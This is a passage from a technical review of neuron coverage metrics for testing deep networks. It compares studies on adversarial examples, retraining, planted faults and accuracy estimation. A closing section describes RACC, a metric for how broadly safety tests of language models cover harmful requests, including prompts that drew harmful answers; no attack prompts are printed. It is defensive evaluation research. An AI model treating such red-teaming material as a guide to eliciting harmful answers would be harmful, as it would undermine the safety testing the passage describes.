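c · L(x + δ) + ‖δ‖ + λ · Σ over layers of D(activity of the layer, U).

L falls as the network moves towards a wrong answer, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. U is perfectly even activity, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far a layer's activity is from U. For a layer of four neurons, D is about 0.45 if they produce 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the activity, and 0 if each produces 25%. Lowering D therefore tends to activate quiet neurons. At a threshold of 0.2, the suites had on average 17% higher neuron coverage than the original pictures.

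The researchers tested 64 combinations of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds. Neuron coverage correlated strongly and positively with the attack's success rate in 2 combinations and negatively in 33. The researchers concluded that higher coverage leads to fewer detected defects.

Their figures support a weaker conclusion, that there is no consistent relation. Only one of the 33 negative correlations was strong (−0.83). The average correlation across the networks was between −0.08 and 0.10 for seven of the eight pairings of attack and threshold. ResNet-56, one of the larger networks, had moderate positive correlations of 0.52 to 0.59 in five of the eight pairings. Even two fully connected MNIST networks that differed mainly in size gave different results.

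The method itself also lowered the correlations. As the weight λ rose, the attack's average success rate fell from 65% at λ = 0 to 53% at λ = 1 and 35% at λ = 100,000. An attack optimized for two goals has to trade one off against the other, so a term that rewarded darker pictures, for example, would probably have reduced its success too. To separate the effects, a tester could add a different term that interferes with the attack just as much but doesn't affect coverage.

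A later experiment suggests that competition is not the whole explanation. In *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023) used a measure of coverage that is highest when each neuron's outputs spread evenly over its range. They altered pictures in several ways and recorded how many of them an ordinary CIFAR-10 network still classified correctly.

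| Goal of the alteration | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (unaltered pictures) | 82% |
| Random noise | 80% |
| Higher coverage only | 81% |
| Wrong answers only (PGD) | 13% |
| Wrong answers and higher coverage (PGD) | 79% |

Adding coverage to PGD made it almost ineffective, which fits the competition explanation. But even when coverage was the only goal, the search caused hardly any errors, no more than random noise did. On the two other datasets that Piat and colleagues used, images altered only to increase coverage reduced accuracy by 2 and 3 percentage points.

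Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective when generating tests, though they do not claim it is useless. For that purpose, the drop in attack success is a real drawback, whatever its cause. DeepXplore had a similar drawback, finding fewer disagreements between networks with its coverage term than without it.

### Unnatural pictures and lopsided answers

Harel-Canada and colleagues also tested whether the altered pictures still looked natural, using two automatic scores from research on image generators. The Inception Score is high if another network confidently assigns each picture to one class and the whole set includes many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the features that such a network extracts from the altered and original pictures. Only 1 of 64 correlations showed naturalness rising strongly with coverage, and 44 showed it falling.

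Naturalness matters because a tester reuses the original picture's label, which is less reliable if the altered picture looks strange. But the attacks already allowed large changes, with PGD budgets of 0.1 to 0.3 per pixel, about three to ten times the budget that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a coverage term would reduce naturalness within a small budget.

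Finally, the researchers measured bias towards particular answers with Pielou's evenness, which ecologists use to describe how equally a population divides into species. If a network's answers on a suite are spread equally over ten digits, evenness is 1. If half the answers are "3" and half are "8", it is ln 2 / ln 10, or about 0.30. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with evenness in 3 of 64 cases and a negative one in 21.

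Harel-Canada and colleagues explain the bias by noting that some classes activate more neurons than others, so a search for higher coverage pushes pictures towards those classes. If the digit 8 activated the most neurons, for example, a search that started from a balanced set of digits could end with many pictures that the network classifies as 8. The suite would have higher coverage but test fewer of the network's possible answers.

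### Adversarial examples in test sets of equal size

Ma and colleagues doubled the size of their test sets when they added adversarial examples, so the extra pictures alone could have raised coverage. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*. A set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures gave a ResNet-20 network a k-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 Carlini and Wagner examples raised it to 63.83%, slightly less than the 64.50% reached by adding 5,000 ordinary pictures instead.

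In their main study, they kept the size of the test sets fixed:

1. Make one altered version of every test picture with a given attack.
2. Choose a mixing ratio at random and fill a set of 1,000 with that mixture of ordinary and altered pictures.
3. Repeat until there are 500 sets, and measure the coverage of each.
4. Compute Spearman's correlation between coverage and the share of altered pictures.

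They did this for nine network-dataset pairs and seven coverage criteria. Sets of 100 and 500 gave similar results. The experiments ran for more than six months. The table shows the lowest and highest correlation across the attacks for three of the criteria. The driving networks predict steering angles, and the speech network recognises spoken words.

| Network and data | k-multisection | Strong activation | Likelihood-based surprise |
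|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.14 to 0.58 | 0.26 to 0.56 | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | −0.04 to 0.12 | −0.18 to 0.16 | −0.01 to 0.31 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | −0.62 to −0.33 | 0.06 to 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.71 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | −0.39 to −0.06 | −0.09 to 0.34 | −0.25 to −0.16 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | −0.11 to 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.19 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | −0.24 to 0.24 | −0.08 to 0.12 | −0.04 to 0.01 |
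| Dave, driving | −0.43 to −0.03 | −0.65 to 0.53 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Chauffeur, driving | −0.99 | 0.16 to 0.81 | 0.71 to 0.99 |
| DeepSpeech, speech | −0.51 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

Coverage based on individual neurons seldom rose with the share of adversarial examples. For k-multisection coverage, only 1 of 29 correlations was positive and at least moderate, and 13 were significantly negative. Among the neuron criteria, strong activation coverage had the most positive correlations that were at least moderate, with 5 of 29. Likelihood-based surprise coverage did much better, with at least a moderate correlation for 5 of the 9 pairs.

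The correlation varied greatly with the type of attack. For strong activation coverage on ResNet-20, it was 0.72 with the fast gradient sign method but at most 0.14 with three attacks that look for smaller changes. On the Dave driving network, it was 0.53 when the researchers blocked part of the picture and −0.65 when they changed the lighting. Similarly, Dong and colleagues had found that adversarial examples that still fooled a network after blurring raised neuron, boundary and strong activation coverage more than fragile ones did. These criteria seem to depend more on how an alteration disturbs the neurons than on whether the network's answer is wrong.

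The good results for surprise coverage depend on its upper limit on surprise scores, which was meant to let testers leave out irrelevant pictures. Chen and colleagues first set the limit to the highest score of any test picture, which excluded nothing. When they lowered it to exclude the most surprising 10%, the correlation on MNIST fell from about 0.91 to between −0.23 and 0.08, and the correlation on ResNet-20 went from clearly positive to about −0.85. Developers have no rule for choosing this limit, so the same tests could appear to support or undermine the metric.

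A correlation near zero also doesn't prove that adversarial examples add no coverage. Suppose ordinary pictures alone cover 60% of a network, adversarial examples cover a partly different 60%, and a half-and-half mixture covers 75%. Coverage then rises and falls as the share of adversarial examples grows, so a rank correlation over the whole range could be close to zero. Chen and colleagues' design shows that coverage is a poor indicator of how many adversarial examples a set contains, but it can't show whether adding some to an ordinary set exercises parts of the network that the ordinary pictures missed.

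### Why coverage criteria miss the difference

Chen and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to the presence of adversarial examples throughout the regions that coverage criteria define, an observation they take from *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019).

Suppose a criterion divides a network's activity into 1,000 regions, and nearly all of them contain adversarial examples. The network correctly classifies an ordinary picture in region 412, and that region now counts as covered. An adversarial example in the same region then adds nothing to coverage. Another ordinary picture, in region 730, raises coverage without revealing an error. Coverage would distinguish failures from correct answers only if the two fell in different regions.

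Smaller regions would not necessarily help, because with a million regions, nearly every new picture would land in an empty one, whether or not the network classified it correctly. Ma and colleagues had found this problem with top-k patterns on ImageNet, where almost every picture had its own pattern.

Li, Ma and their co-authors also suggest that earlier tools found many errors because they searched for adversarial inputs, and probably not because they reached high coverage. DeepXplore's own comparison fits this explanation, as do the figures of Piat and colleagues, in which searching for wrong answers was effective but searching for coverage was not. But Li and Ma's paper is short and preliminary, and Chen and colleagues note that it used only two datasets.

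Chen and colleagues also studied natural errors, using sets made up only of unaltered pictures. They examined 61 combinations of network and criterion. The correlation between coverage and the share of errors was not significant in about 74% of the combinations, weakly positive in 21% and negative in 5%.

This result is less damaging than it seems, because the sets hardly differed in how many errors they contained. LeNet-5 gets about 13 of every 1,000 MNIST digits wrong, and random sets of that size typically vary by only about 4 errors. Chen and colleagues blame the small number of natural errors, but the sets differ little even where errors are common. VGG-19 gets about 353 of every 1,000 ImageNet pictures wrong, and random sets vary by about 15. In the mixed sets, by contrast, the share of altered pictures could be anything from 0% to 100%. A fairer test of natural errors would use some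 sets chosen to have many errors and others chosen to have few.

### Retraining on tests that raise coverage

A weak link between coverage and failures would matter less if tests that raise coverage helped to repair a network. For each of their retrained networks, Dong and colleagues calculated how much the adversarial examples had raised the test set's coverage and how much the CLEVER score had changed after retraining. They found no correlation between the two for any criterion except top-k neuron coverage, where the correlation was negative on CIFAR-10.

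On CIFAR-10, the gains in robustness correlated moderately with two measures of how well a retrained network preserved the original network's behaviour. The correlation did not appear on MNIST. Dong and colleagues suggest generating tests that improve such measures, because they take much less computation than CLEVER scores.

All of Dong and colleagues' retraining data came from attacks, so the differences in coverage came mostly from the type of attack and network. They did not compare tests that raise coverage with similar tests that do not. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, which repeats and extends a 2020 study by Shenao Yan and six co-authors. They used the fuzzer DeepHunter in a loop:

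1. Split the training pictures into batches.
2. Alter the pictures in one batch at random, for example by changing their brightness or rotating them.
3. Keep each altered picture that the network gets wrong and that raises coverage.
4. Add these pictures to the training data and retrain the network.
5. Repeat with the next batch, testing the retrained network.

They then ran the loop again but kept only misclassified pictures that did not raise coverage. If coverage helps identify valuable tests, the first set of networks should be better. They found no significant difference on eleven measures of quality, most of them based on adversarial examples. The p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if coverage had no effect, ranged from 0.079 to 0.487. The p-value for the share of adversarial examples that the networks got wrong was 0.245.

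This is the most direct evidence against using coverage to choose retraining data, because every picture in both groups caused a failure and the groups differed in whether the pictures raised coverage. It does not prove that coverage has no effect, since a small benefit could have gone unnoticed and two of the p-values were fairly close to the usual 0.05 threshold.

Yang and colleagues also repeated the 2020 experiment, in which researchers added more and more coverage-raising tests to the training data and retrained the original network each time. No measure of quality rose or fell steadily. Yang and colleagues conclude that quality does not improve as coverage increases. This goes a little too far, because a measure can dip along the way and still improve overall.

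### Failures that retraining did not repair

In the same study, PGD and the fast gradient sign method produced significantly higher error rates than DeepHunter. A gradient attack is therefore the better choice for a developer who only wants to find failures. DeepHunter did no better when limited to changes of pixel values, such as brightness and noise, than when limited to changes such as rotation and blurring.

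But the methods found different failures. After training on examples from gradient attacks, networks were significantly less accurate on DeepHunter's tests than before. Training on DeepHunter's tests did not fix the failures that gradient attacks had found. Yan and co-authors had suggested that this was because DeepHunter rotates and blurs images, which gradient attacks don't do. Yang and colleagues ruled this out as the full explanation, because the failures remained even when DeepHunter changed only pixel values.

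Coverage may not explain these extra failures, because an unguided search making the same random changes might have found mostly the same ones. Yang and colleagues compared DeepHunter with gradient attacks but not with an unguided version of DeepHunter.

Retraining can improve robustness if testers choose the tests differently. *RobOT* (2021) selects tests by the network's loss. The developer sets the accuracy that the network must keep under attack. The tool then repeatedly generates tests, retrains the network and measures that accuracy until the network meets the requirement or the testing budget runs out.

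The loss by itself is an imperfect guide, because some pictures are much easier than others to push to a high loss. RobOT therefore also estimates how close a test is to the highest loss within its own budget. For an L∞ budget, the measure is

ε · ‖g‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x, g⟩,

where g is the gradient of the loss at the altered picture x′, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of its entries' absolute values, and the angle brackets multiply the change and the gradient pixel by pixel and add up the results. Suppose a picture has two pixels, g = (3, −2) and ε = 0.1. The first part is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If the change so far is (0.1, 0), the second part is 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 is roughly how much further the loss could rise. If the change is (0.1, −0.1), the second part is 0.5 and the measure is 0, so the search has gone as far as the gradient can take it.

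*RobOT* reports a 67.02% increase in robustness, 50.65% more than the improvement from DeepGini, which prioritizes tests where the network's prediction is uncertain. It measures robustness as accuracy under the fast gradient sign method and PGD. Both attacks raise the loss, as RobOT does, so RobOT resembles adversarial training and its success is not surprising. It is still a useful contrast with coverage, because a high loss means that the network performs badly on a picture, while new neuron activity may mean only that the picture is unusual.

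### Training a network for higher coverage

Instead of choosing tests by coverage, a developer could train the network so that its training data cover it better. The idea comes from the suspicion that adversarial examples exploit parts of the network that training left unused. Piat and colleagues tested it by having the training algorithm minimise

loss − ν · coverage,

with ν = 100. They compared the result with ordinary and PGD-trained networks. The last column below is for pictures altered only to raise coverage.

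| Training, CIFAR-10 | Unaltered | PGD | Carlini and Wagner | Higher coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82% | 13% | 14% | 81% |
| For higher coverage | 81% | 28% | 14% | 58% |
| On PGD examples | 79% | 71% | 74% | 82% |

Training for coverage more than doubled accuracy under PGD attack, but PGD training raised it much further. Results were similar on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, where accuracy under PGD attack was 24% after ordinary training, 47% after training for coverage and 88% after PGD training.

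The gain from coverage training may be smaller than it looks. On CIFAR-10, it gave no improvement against the Carlini and Wagner attack. A defence that stops one attack but not another of similar strength may have made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them, as defensive distillation did.

Piat and colleagues' tables show that on all three datasets, the coverage-trained network was more fragile than the ordinary one when pictures were altered to raise coverage. On CIFAR-10, the coverage-trained network's accuracy fell to 58%, while the ordinary network's stayed at 81%. These results contradict their statement that coverage training slightly improved on ordinary training in every measure of adversarial robustness. They also found that combining coverage with adversarial training never beat adversarial training alone.

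They conclude that coverage is not a relevant metric for measuring or improving robustness. Their evidence about improving robustness is fairly strong, at least for their own measure of coverage. They do not report the perturbation budget, so their accuracies cannot be compared with those of other studies.

### The same question about ordinary code

Inozemtseva and Holmes also found low correlations in a study of Java programs. Dong and colleagues modelled their study on that one, and Harel-Canada and colleagues compare their results with it. Chen and colleagues also cite a study of C and C++ programs by Namin and Andrews, who found that coverage sometimes correlated with fault detection when test suite size was held fixed.

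The correlation was modest but positive in the Java programs, while in networks it was often absent and sometimes negative, so a developer cannot rely even on its direction. Part of this difference may come from how the test suites were built. Inozemtseva and Holmes drew theirs from tests that programmers had written to check different things, while researchers on networks mostly mixed or altered pictures from one test set.

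Another finding from ordinary software may help explain the gap. Zhang and Mesbah, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that the number of assertions in a test suite correlated strongly with its ability to detect faults. An assertion is a line in a test that checks a result, such as whether the museum charged a visitor of 65 the right price. A test without assertions can run every line of a program and detect no faults. For networks, testers usually check only the final label, so a picture can activate new neurons without giving the tester anything new to check.

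Repairing a network also differs from repairing ordinary software. Correcting the > in the museum's program leaves the other prices unchanged, but retraining adjusts all of a network's weights at once, and Dong and colleagues point out that the result can be rather different from the original network. A test that reveals a fault in ordinary software is therefore valuable almost by definition, while the value of such a test for repairing a network depends on how retraining with it changes the network.

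### The studies side by side

| Study | Design | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 100 networks, same test set for each dataset | τ between neuron coverage and CLEVER score | −0.16 to −0.29 |
| Dong and colleagues | 75 retrained networks | Correlation between gains in coverage and in robustness | None, apart from one negative |
| Harel-Canada and colleagues | 2,095 altered test suites, eight networks | Correlation between neuron coverage and attack success | 2 of 64 strong and positive, 33 negative |
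| Chen and colleagues | Sets of equal size, nine pairs of network and dataset | Spearman correlation between coverage and share of adversarial inputs | Mostly weak or negative for neuron criteria, at least moderate for surprise on five pairs |
| Yang and colleagues | Retraining on failures that do or do not raise coverage | Eleven quality measures | No significant difference |
| *RobOT* | Retraining on tests chosen by loss | Accuracy under attack | 67.02% increase |
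| Piat and colleagues | Training for higher coverage | Accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 | 28%, against 13% for ordinary and 71% for PGD training |
| Inozemtseva and Holmes | 31,000 suites for five Java programs | Correlation between code coverage and faults detected, at equal size | Low to moderate |

Most of the networks were small and are now old. LeNet, which three of the groups used for MNIST, dates from 1998, and Yang and colleagues' smallest version had 3,246 parameters. Their largest network had about 34 million. The other common designs, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet, date from 2014 and 2015. Piat and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 82% accurate in 2023, while Mądry and colleagues had reached 95.2% in 2017. None of the networks that these researchers name is a transformer, the type used in current language models and many image classifiers.

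Only Chen and colleagues included ImageNet. There, none of their seven criteria had a correlation above 0.34 with the share of adversarial inputs. The correlation for likelihood-based surprise coverage, which had reached 0.92 on MNIST, never exceeded 0.19. The group suspects that surprise scores become less reliable when a network makes many mistakes, because the scores depend on the class the network predicts. Their two ImageNet networks were 65% and 68% accurate, so a more accurate network might give a different result.

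## Whether results on adversarial examples carry over to other defects

Most experiments that found little connection between coverage and failures used adversarial examples as the failures. Developers also worry about mislabelled training data, badly chosen settings and photographs taken in bad weather. Coverage might be more or less closely connected to these problems than to adversarial examples.

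### What developers report as faults

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, collected faults that developers had met in practice. They read 477 discussions on the programming question site Stack Overflow and 582 code changes and problem reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. Only 149 of these 1,059 items concerned a fault specific to deep learning. The researchers discarded ordinary programming mistakes, such as a loop that stops at the wrong point.

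Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners added 226 faults, including faults of 27 types not found in the written material. The final taxonomy has 375 faults of 92 types. In a survey of 21 other developers, at least half had encountered the faults in 13 of the taxonomy's 15 categories.

The taxonomy has five top-level categories. Ahmed and colleagues sorted faults from an existing benchmark into them, and four of the five came up:

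| Category | Faults | What they were |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 13 | Badly chosen settings such as the learning rate (7), missing preparation of the training data (3), wrong loss function (2), wrong optimisation algorithm (1) |
| Model | 10 | Wrong activation function (5), wrong type of network (3), problems with layers (2) |
| Tensors and inputs | 1 | Data in the wrong shape |
| API | 1 | Wrong use of a library |

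An adversarial example does not belong in this table of causes, but the cause of a network's fragility might. In Nakkiran's black and white pictures, for instance, wrong labels, a fault in the training data, made the network fragile. But if a network is fragile because its developers trained it only for accuracy, calling that a wrong loss function stretches the term.

A network with none of the 92 types of fault in the taxonomy would almost certainly still have adversarial examples, since Szegedy and colleagues found them for every picture on every network they studied. A developer who finds adversarial examples therefore can't conclude from them whether the network has any of these faults.

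The taxonomy can't show how much fragility matters, though, because developers ask for help with problems they notice, and they may never notice fragility unless someone attacks the network. Humbatova and colleagues warn that Stack Overflow and GitHub mostly contain problems in code, which is why they added the interviews.

### Faults that someone planted

In *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) used the taxonomy and two similar studies to design 35 ways of planting a fault. They built 24 of them into the tool that Kim and colleagues later used. They left out faults that crash the program, because any test would reveal those.

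DeepCrime counts a fault as detected only if the gap in accuracy between sound and faulty copies is statistically significant and at least half a standard deviation. If the standard deviation across retrained copies is 0.4 percentage points, a gap of 0.2 points meets the second condition.

To score a test set, the tool compares it with the training data, to which the network is most sensitive. For each kind of fault,

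score = (versions of the fault that both the test set and the training data detect) / (versions that the training data detect).

Suppose the fault is deleting part of the training data. The training data detect any deletion from 5% to 99%, but the test set detects only deletions from 25% to 99%. The score is 0.74/0.94, or about 0.79.

The inputs that do well on this measure differ from those that attacks produce. In DeepCrime, an input helps expose a planted fault only if the sound network gets it right and the faulty one gets it wrong, so an adversarial example that fools the sound network doesn't help. Pictures that the sound network only just gets right should be more useful. Kim and colleagues' harmlessly altered pictures, which were probably of this kind, detected 46 mutants, compared with 44 for the ordinary test set.

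Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella report that DeepCrime separates weak test sets from strong ones much better than DeepMutation++, a tool that alters networks after training. This comparison of two mutation tools doesn't show whether coverage predicts the detection of planted faults better than it predicts the success of attacks.

Such evidence is scarce partly because of the computation required. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) points out that planting faults before training takes a lot of computation because the network has to be retrained each time. Training 20 copies of each of the 101 mutants that Kim and colleagues made would take 2,020 runs, plus 20 for the sound network, whereas an attack needs only one trained network.

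### Ordinary mistakes and varied tests

Mistakes on unaltered pictures are much easier to collect than adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues found that coverage seldom correlated with the number of these mistakes either, though their test sets all contained similar numbers of them.

Counting failures may also be the wrong way to judge a coverage metric, which is meant to measure the breadth of testing, because one fault can cause many failures. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* instead counts clusters of similar failures. A coverage metric could correlate well with that count even if it correlates weakly with the number of failures.

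Testers can also measure how varied the inputs are, without looking inside the network under test. Kim and colleagues describe one such metric, Input Domain Coverage. It uses a separate network to compress each input into a short list of numbers that capture how the inputs vary, then measures how many combinations of values the tests include.

Suppose two of these numbers describe the slant and thickness of a handwritten digit, and each can be low, medium or high, which gives nine combinations. A test set with thin upright digits, thick upright digits and thin slanted digits covers three of them, or 33%. Adding a thick slanted digit would raise coverage, even though the set already had thick digits and slanted digits. Neuron coverage misses such new combinations, as it did with the clown's red nose.

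Kim and colleagues report that Input Domain Coverage correlates strongly with fault detection. This is a better result than most neuron criteria achieve on adversarial examples, but both the metric and the type of failure differ, so the improvement can't be attributed to the type of failure alone.

### Changes too large for a perturbation budget

A network can learn to recognise castles by the cloudy skies behind them. A change limited to a small ε cannot turn a clear sky cloudy, so an attack within that limit will not reveal this defect. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues built a search that can make changes of this kind in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021).

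They used a generator, a network that turns random numbers and a class name into a realistic picture of that class. The search works like this:

1. Generate a picture of a palace that the classifier gets right.
2. Change the activations in the generator's first six layers, which control things like objects and setting rather than fine detail.
3. Follow the gradient until the classifier confidently answers "castle".
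4. Compare the two pictures to see what changed.

The generator was asked for a palace, so the search can use "palace" as the label and needs no new labels. But this label is less reliable than the label in a search with a small ε. In earlier experiments by the same group, people agreed about 80% of the time that the altered picture still showed the original class.

Dunn and colleagues planted eight biases by retraining classifiers on a few hundred chosen pictures each, then ran 200 searches per classifier. They looked at each result and recorded whether the irrelevant feature had visibly changed in the telling direction. Here are four of the eight:

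| Planted bias | Tests that show it, starting from the first class | Starting from the second |
|---|---|---|
| Alp if the colours are strong, volcano if weak | 94% | 88% |
| Palace if the sky is clear, castle if cloudy | 67% | 73% |
| Orange if there are leaves, lemon if not | 69% | 11% |
| Coffee mug if the handle is on the right, cup if on the left | 15% | 16% |

The researchers admit that these judgements were partly subjective, but the search targeted only wrong answers and used no information about the planted bias. They think the figure for lemons was low because the generator rarely produces images of lemons with leaves.

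They put the figure for small pixel changes at 0%, which follows from what they counted. A small change could still make the biased classifier call a palace a castle, but nobody could tell from the picture that the sky was the reason.

To find out whether the two methods reveal the same faults in ordinary networks, Dunn and colleagues used each method to generate tests that two such networks failed, then ran those tests on two adversarially trained networks. If the faults were the same, adversarial training should have fixed the failures from both methods about equally. The table shows the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks.

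| Tests made to fool | Small pixel changes | Changes through the generator |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 56% and 53% | 27% and 24% |
| ResNet-50 | 36% and 32% | 25% and 22% |

Adversarial training helped less against the generator's changes, especially in the tests made for EfficientNet-B4. Dunn and colleagues conclude that the faults are different. A baseline on unaltered generated pictures would strengthen the evidence, because adversarially trained networks might do worse on those too. Some apparent errors may also come from pictures whose true class had changed. Even so, good robust accuracy clearly gives little assurance about such changes.

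Dunn and colleagues did not measure coverage, so their experiment can't show whether it works better or worse on the defects they studied than on adversarial examples. Criteria that consider each neuron separately would probably miss the palace fault, because ordinary tests with clear palaces and cloudy castles already activate whatever neurons respond to palaces and clouds, and only the combination is new. Vekariya and colleagues did use coverage to search for failures in fog and rain, and found some, but they ran no unguided search for comparison.

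### Tests drawn from real use

All of these methods look for failures. Software engineers call this debug testing and distinguish it from operational testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in use. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) argues that operational testing suits neural networks better, because developers expect a network to make some mistakes, one failing input hardly helps them to repair it, and its accuracy depends on where people use it.

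Their example is a hospital that wants to use a network trained abroad to read its scans. The hospital can easily collect scans from its own patients and machines, but finding the correct label may take a biopsy. It therefore needs a precise estimate of accuracy from few labels.

If the true accuracy is p and the hospital labels n scans at random, the standard deviation of its estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.8, that is 4 percentage points for 100 scans and 2 for 400.

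A better choice of scans reduces the number. Suppose that half of the scans come from an old machine, on which the network is 55% accurate, and half from a new one, on which it is 95% accurate. A random sample might by chance contain too many scans from the old machine and make the network look worse than it is. Taking exactly half from each removes this source of error. In general,

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between the groups' averages.

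The total variance here is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, of which 0.1475 is within the groups and 0.04 is between them. Sampling equally from both machines removes the between-group part, so the hospital needs about 21% fewer labels for the same precision.

Li, Cao and colleagues see structural coverage as a version of this idea, since it too divides inputs into groups that should behave alike and makes sure that none is left out. They form their groups from the last hidden layer, splitting each neuron's range into 20 sections, much as k-multisection coverage does. They then choose a sample T that resembles the full collection S by minimising the cross-entropy

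−Σ P_S(z) · log P_T(z),

where P_S(z) and P_T(z) are the shares of S and T that fall in group z. If 90% of the scans fall in one group and 10% in another, a sample of nine and one gives 0.33, while five and five gives 0.69. A coverage criterion would score both samples at 100%. Li, Cao and colleagues show that minimising the cross-entropy amounts to maximising coverage if one assumes that every group is equally common. The method needs an approximation that treats the neurons separately, because the number of combinations is far too large.

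In 20 experiments with digits, road scenes and ImageNet photographs, the method needed on average between 38% and 71% as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. Three of the networks were trained on data in which two classes had swapped labels, and for these it needed 38% to 50%. A simpler method, which groups inputs by the network's confidence, needed only 20% as many labels as random sampling on the best sound network but roughly three to four times as many on the faulty ones, whose confidence was a poor guide to their mistakes.

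The information that k-multisection coverage uses was useful for estimating accuracy, although coverage itself seldom rose as the share of adversarial examples increased. Estimating accuracy is a different task from finding more failures, which the method does not try to do.

Operational testing is also unlikely to reveal rare failures. If a network fails on one input in 10,000, a sample of 180 inputs, the largest in the main experiments, has less than a 2% chance of including a failure. And the estimate holds only while future inputs resemble the collected ones, but an attacker can choose unusual inputs.

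### Failures of meaning in language models

Safety testers want to know whether any prompt can make a language model give a harmful answer. For an image classifier, a tester can define failure as a change of label when the input changes by at most ε. No such rule works for harm, because two refusals can have hardly a word in common and both be acceptable, while removing "not" from medical advice can make it dangerous.

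Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, give two reasons why neuron criteria suit this task badly. First, boundary, strong activation and k-multisection coverage all need every neuron's range over the training data, which is practical to compute for thousands of neurons but not for models with billions of parameters. Second, most of a language model's activity has nothing to do with safety, and a prompt on any new subject changes that activity.

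RACC therefore measures coverage along a small number of directions in the model's activity:

1. Collect 100 harmful requests that span the categories of harm to be tested.
2. Record the model's activity on them in its middle layers, and find the 64 directions along which this activity varies most.
3. For each test prompt x, compute fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ₀), where h(x) is the activity, μ₀ its average over the 100 requests and vⱼ the direction.
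4. Turn these numbers into six coverage scores.

Three of the scores measure each direction separately and closely follow neuron coverage, top-k coverage and k-multisection coverage. The other three measure combinations of directions, such as the share of pairs that at least one prompt activates together. Suppose there are four directions, one prompt activates the first two, and another activates only the third. Coverage of single directions is then 3/4 (75%), but coverage of pairs is 1/6 (about 17%).

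Wei and colleagues started with a set of harmful requests and added the same number of prompts of different kinds. The table shows the average rise in coverage over three models, on two collections of harmful requests. The neuron figures are averages over five criteria that can run on language models.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
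|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Reworded copies | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless requests | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Prompts that drew a harmful answer | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

Adding successful attacks raised coverage under the neuron criteria more than adding other harmful requests did, but adding harmless prompts raised it more than twice as much as the attacks did. Yuan and colleagues had found a similar problem with images, where alterations that caused no errors raised coverage under several criteria. On this evidence, neuron criteria are no better at detecting failures of meaning than at detecting adversarial examples.

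RACC's main advantage is that harmless prompts don't raise its scores. It is less certain that successful attacks raise them more than extra harmful requests do. After varying the settings on one model, Wei and colleagues wrote that successful attacks consistently raised the three single-direction scores more, but their tables show this in only one of 24 comparisons.

Another experiment tested breadth without depending on whether attacks succeed. Wei and colleagues built sets of 100 harmful requests, each covering either two or ten categories of harm. RACC's average score was 52% higher for the sets with ten categories, while scores on the neuron criteria were 1% higher. Kim and colleagues think a coverage metric should detect this kind of difference.

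RACC can also help testers choose prompts. On SorryBench, RACC was used to select half of a pool in which half of the prompts were harmless or repetitive, and 70% of the prompts it selected were useful. Selecting by the neuron criteria gave 25%, worse than the 50% expected from random selection.

The 100 starting requests limit what RACC can find. Its score was 25% lower for categories missing from those requests than for categories they included. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the metric measures the intended concepts, which seems right. But it also means that testers can't rely on RACC to reward tests for a kind of harm that nobody thought to include. The models had 7 to 13 billion parameters. The method needs access to their internal activity, so outside testers can't apply it to a model available only through a company's service.

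### What a benchmark of real faults would need

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers and lists the relation between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem. It also calls for standard ways to evaluate coverage-guided testing. Without a shared collection of faults, each group chooses its own failures, and nobody can tell whether two results differ because of the metric or the defect.

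*TensorMutation* (2026) cites a survey that found 16 studies with datasets of real faults. All but one of the datasets cover faults in the program rather than in the data. They therefore largely omit wrong labels and unrepresentative pictures, which inspecting the code would not reveal.

Real faults also occur together. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) compares faulty programs with their repaired versions, and a single repair can change both the last layer's activation function and the loss function. DeepCrime plants one kind of fault at a time, so a test set that detects each fault alone might perform differently when two are present.

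A benchmark that could settle the dispute would need at least:

- a faulty and a repaired version of each system, with enough retrained copies to separate the fault from chance,
- faults in data as well as code, singly and in combination,
- fragility within a stated norm and ε as one class of defect among several,
- test sets of equal size, some of them drawn from real use,
- a record of which fault causes each failure, so that testers can count faults instead of failing inputs.

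Testers could then measure how well coverage predicts whether tests detect each class of defect, and compare the results. For language models, people would also have to judge the models' answers.

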